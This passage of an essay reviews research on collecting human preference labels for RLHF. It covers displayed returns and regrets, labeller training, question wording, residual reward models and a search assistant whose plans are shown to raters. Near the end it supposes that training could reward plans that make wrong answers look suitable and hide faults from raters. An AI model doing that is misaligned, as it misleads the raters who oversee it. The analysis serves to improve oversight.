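In the first experiment, crowdworkers learned the game by playing it. Besides moves, coins and the destination, the game had roadblocks that subtracted a point and sheep that subtracted 50 and ended the game. The crowdworkers then compared 35 to 50 pairs of clips, answering the question "Which shows better behavior?" For each pair, 39 of them saw the clips' returns, 43 saw the regrets (under the name "opportunity cost") and 42 saw neither. Nobody told those who saw the figures to use them.

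People still used the figures they were shown. A strict version of the return rule, which always picks the clip with the higher return, matched 75.3% of the choices made by people who saw returns and 48.6% of those made by people who saw neither figure. The strict regret rule matched 75.8% of choices with regrets on screen and 55.9% without. Both differences were highly significant.

To see whether this helped the algorithm, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned reward functions from many subsets of the choices, using the rule that matched the display. They worked out the best way to play under each learned function and scored that play with the game's real rewards. Play counted as near-optimal if

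(its score − score of random play) / (best possible score − score of random play) > 0.9

The algorithm reached near-optimal play more often when trained on choices from people who saw returns than on choices from people who saw no figures, except with the largest training sets, where the two tied. Showing people regrets helped in a similar way.

The display may not explain all of the improvement for returns. A further round of labelling, with 25, 22 and 8 people in the three groups, added pairs in which one clip ended the game early. These pairs made up about 46% of the data from people who saw returns, 41% from people who saw regrets and 21% from people who saw neither.

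An algorithm that uses the return rule depends heavily on pairs of clips with different lengths, because only these show how many points the van loses per move. If every move were worth one point more, two three-move clips would each gain three points and the difference between them would stay the same, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. The penalty matters because a van that loses no points for moving gains nothing by reaching its destination sooner. The group without figures labelled far fewer pairs of different lengths.

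The regret rule doesn't have this weakness, so the result for regrets is more convincing. But the different mixes of clips could have affected how often either rule matched people's choices.

The display is also impractical, as the researchers acknowledge. Calculating the figures requires the true reward function, and a developer who had that would not need to learn it from people. The researchers therefore tried two ways of influencing labellers without showing them figures.

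### Training labellers and rewording the question

In the training experiment, ten people learned to calculate a clip's return, ten learned to judge the best possible final total, and ten learned neither. If two clips have the same start, the one with the higher possible total has the lower regret. The trained groups practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and were told what not to do. For example, people trained on returns were told not to choose a van just because it looked likely to score more later.

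Everyone then labelled pairs without figures. Each group covered the same 500 pairs, which removed the problem of unequal mixes. In the wording experiment, nobody received special training and only the question changed:

| | Return rule: comparison group | Return rule: influenced group | Regret rule: comparison group | Regret rule: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
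| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The percentages are the shares of choices that matched each strict rule. Training clearly worked in the game where people had learned the rule, but the experiment also changed the question. Trained people had to say which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", while the others said which path they preferred. Some of the effect may come from asking people for the figure. The significance tests also treat the 500 choices in a group as independent, although ten people made them, so one or two unusual labellers could affect the results more than the tests account for.

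About a quarter of the trained groups' choices still broke the rule they had learned. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers told to follow certain preferences do so or fall back on their own values. The trained groups here mostly followed instructions, even when they had doubts. People trained on returns rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 on average, and people trained on regret at 6.3, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

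Training on regret led to better learned reward functions, but training on returns did not, even though the labels fitted the algorithm's assumption much better than before. The likely cause is again a shortage of clips that ended early, which appeared in only 72 of the 500 pairs. Results improved for every group when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early.

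### A new game

A practical training scheme has to work on tasks whose rewards nobody knows yet. To test this, the researchers trained people on the driving game, then had them judge clips of a spaceship travelling to Earth, a task with different rewards. People trained on returns still followed the return rule, which matched 86.3% of their choices. People trained on regret followed the regret rule no more closely than people with no such training.

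Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group found it harder to focus, but its average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for the return group. The groups differed more in how they rated their ability to work out the figure they had learned, at 4.6 for regret and 6.0 for returns. The calculation may have been too hard, especially on an unfamiliar map. Teaching the regret rule also had less room to help, because the rule already matched 72.9% of the choices of people who had learned neither rule.

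The regret group's choices still produced near-optimal play more often than the comparison group's, even though they did not agree more closely with the rule. Each group had ten people, and the researchers compared the curves by eye, so differences of this kind, including those in the other experiments, may be partly due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes the least work of these methods. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes made choices fit the return rule significantly better. Asking about decision-making did not significantly change how well choices fit regret, but both rewordings led to better learned reward functions.

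A further experiment added tunnels that carried the van to a random place. With luck, a poor decision could now lead to a good result, as buying a lottery ticket sometimes does. The researchers asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer them towards a third rule, which counts where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. The question significantly improved how well people's choices fit the regret rule, but not how well they fit the third rule. Wording can evidently influence labellers in ways the designer didn't intend, so a project should test a new question before relying on it.

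In all four comparison groups in the table, the regret rule matched people's choices better than the return rule did. A developer could therefore change the algorithm's assumption without changing what labellers are shown. This takes more computation, because an algorithm that uses regret has to re-estimate the best possible play whenever it updates its reward estimates. Some newer methods avoid this by learning behaviour directly from preferences, without a separate reward function.

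### Are labels that fit also truer?

Labels that fit an algorithm's assumption are not necessarily a better record of what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that they change only how a person expresses their hidden reward function when choosing, and leave the function itself unchanged.

The two clips of the van show why this is a reasonable defence. If the algorithm assumes the return rule, a person who sincerely prefers B gives it false information about the rewards. The same person would answer A, and give it true information, if asked which clip had better immediate outcomes. Both answers are honest, because they answer different questions. The problem arises when the algorithm treats an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

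The defence depends on people having a reward function that stays fixed while the interface changes. People in the game had one because the researchers had taught everyone the rewards and excluded those who failed a comprehension test. The researchers could also check what the algorithm learned against those known rewards. A person comparing two chatbot answers about grief has no such list of points, so nobody can check what an algorithm learns from their choices in the same way.

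Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often have no settled view on questions of value and construct a preference on the spot from whatever cues are present. If so, rewording a question might help create the preference that the question is supposed to measure. Their survey offers a little support. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 1 to 100, including two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The average rating differed by 17.7 points within a pair, though the difference was significant for only one of the two. The evidence is limited because the survey used only two pairs and reworded the prompts being rated, not the question.

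Even a person with fixed values may not apply the regret rule as the algorithm assumes, because regret depends on what counts as the best possible play. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that labellers' preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do. Someone who doubts that the van can find its way back would judge clip A more harshly than someone who expects it to turn round.

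Wrong figures are a more serious danger. Every figure in the first experiment was correct, and people followed them without being asked to. If a developer calculated returns from a mistaken reward function, labellers might follow those too. Their choices would then fit the return rule very well, so the data would show no sign of a problem, and the algorithm would learn the developer's mistake. Researchers could test how readily people notice wrong figures by showing some of them figures based on deliberately altered rewards.

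In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of collecting repeated judgements from 360 people who evaluated text summaries and image colours. They argue that measuring preferences is first a problem of interface design and then one of modelling, and that this also applies to RLHF.

### Robot clips with a score on top

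People do not always follow a displayed score. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a window. Their method starts from a rough reward that the developer supplies, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the window, and uses human preferences to learn a correction:

Total reward = developer's rough reward + learned correction

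Five volunteers gave 400 preferences. For each one, they watched two animated clips side by side, with the simulator's own total reward shown above each clip, and pressed an arrow key to choose. The instructions discouraged ties, and the totals were meant to help with doubtful cases.

According to Cao and colleagues, most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total "in comparisons of this kind", meaning pairs like one they illustrate. A movement can earn many points and still look clumsy or indirect. The volunteers could see how a movement looked, whereas people had to add up the van's score in the driving game. Players of the driving game had also just learned that the score was what mattered.

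This is limited evidence that the volunteers judged independently of the score, because the paper doesn't say how many pairs were of this kind or how many choices went against the score, and nobody judged the clips without seeing it. The volunteers may have gone against the score only where one clip was plainly clumsy and followed it everywhere else. The score was meant to guide them in close cases, but choices made that way would teach the algorithm what the simulator rewards instead of what the volunteers consider good movement. An untested robot in the real world would also have no such score to display.

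The robot did learn faster than with an existing method, but that comparison tests the rough reward, not the display. In another of the team's experiments, a programmed labeller's choices were reversed 10% of the time. A robot trained by an existing method then pressed a button successfully in only 16% of attempts, while one that also had a hand-written rough reward succeeded in 98.8%. When 15% of the choices were reversed, the success rates fell to 2.3% and 46%. So a display that changes even a tenth of the labels for the worse could ruin the training, although errors caused by a display would probably be less random than these.

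### A search assistant that explains the question to its raters

Raters can also see text written by the model in training, such as the query analysis in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*. The model is a search assistant for RedNote, a Chinese social media site, and it summarises users' posts and web pages to answer searches. It first analyses the query to plan its answer, then selects evidence and writes the answer. Raters see the plan and the evidence while scoring each answer for accuracy, safety and format and then ranking the answers against each other.

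Raters have good reason to see the plan, because training rewards its quality among other things. But a wrong plan could mislead them. One searcher asked which gate to use for Baixi, a part of the Changbai Mountain scenic area, and an earlier version of the assistant gave directions to a different entrance, the West Slope. If its plan had said that the searcher wanted the West Slope, the directions would have matched the plan, and a hurried rater might have approved them. Training could then reward plans that make answers look suitable, whether or not those plans describe what the searcher meant. Such a plan would hide the fault from raters, whereas a critique at least directs them to possible faults.

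The developers take precautions against anchoring, but mainly against anchoring on the reasoning and citations of the automated judges that score the assistant's answers. One group of raters sees this material, and a "blind" group scores the answers without it. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups. The paper does not make clear whether the blind group also works without the assistant's plan. If both groups see the plan, a misleading one could sway them in the same direction, leaving no disagreement for the experts to notice.

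In the developers' tests, the system's automated judges, calibrated on human ratings, picked the answer that people preferred in about 86% of 2,800 comparisons, against 71% and 72% for two other methods. But if the plans had biased the human ratings, judges that learned the same bias would also score well on this test.

A trial on live search traffic provides a more independent check. The share of sessions in which people stayed on an answer for more than five seconds rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which they immediately searched again fell by 2.81%. These changes reflect the whole training method, and a searcher can spend more than five seconds on a wrong answer.

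The effect of showing raters the plan is therefore unknown. The paper does not report how the scores of the blind and assisted groups differed, or which group the senior experts sided with more often. RedNote should already have the records it needs to publish those figures, which would show how the judges' reasoning affects the ratings. To measure the plan's effect, RedNote would need some raters to score the same answers without seeing the plan, including answers whose plans misread the question.
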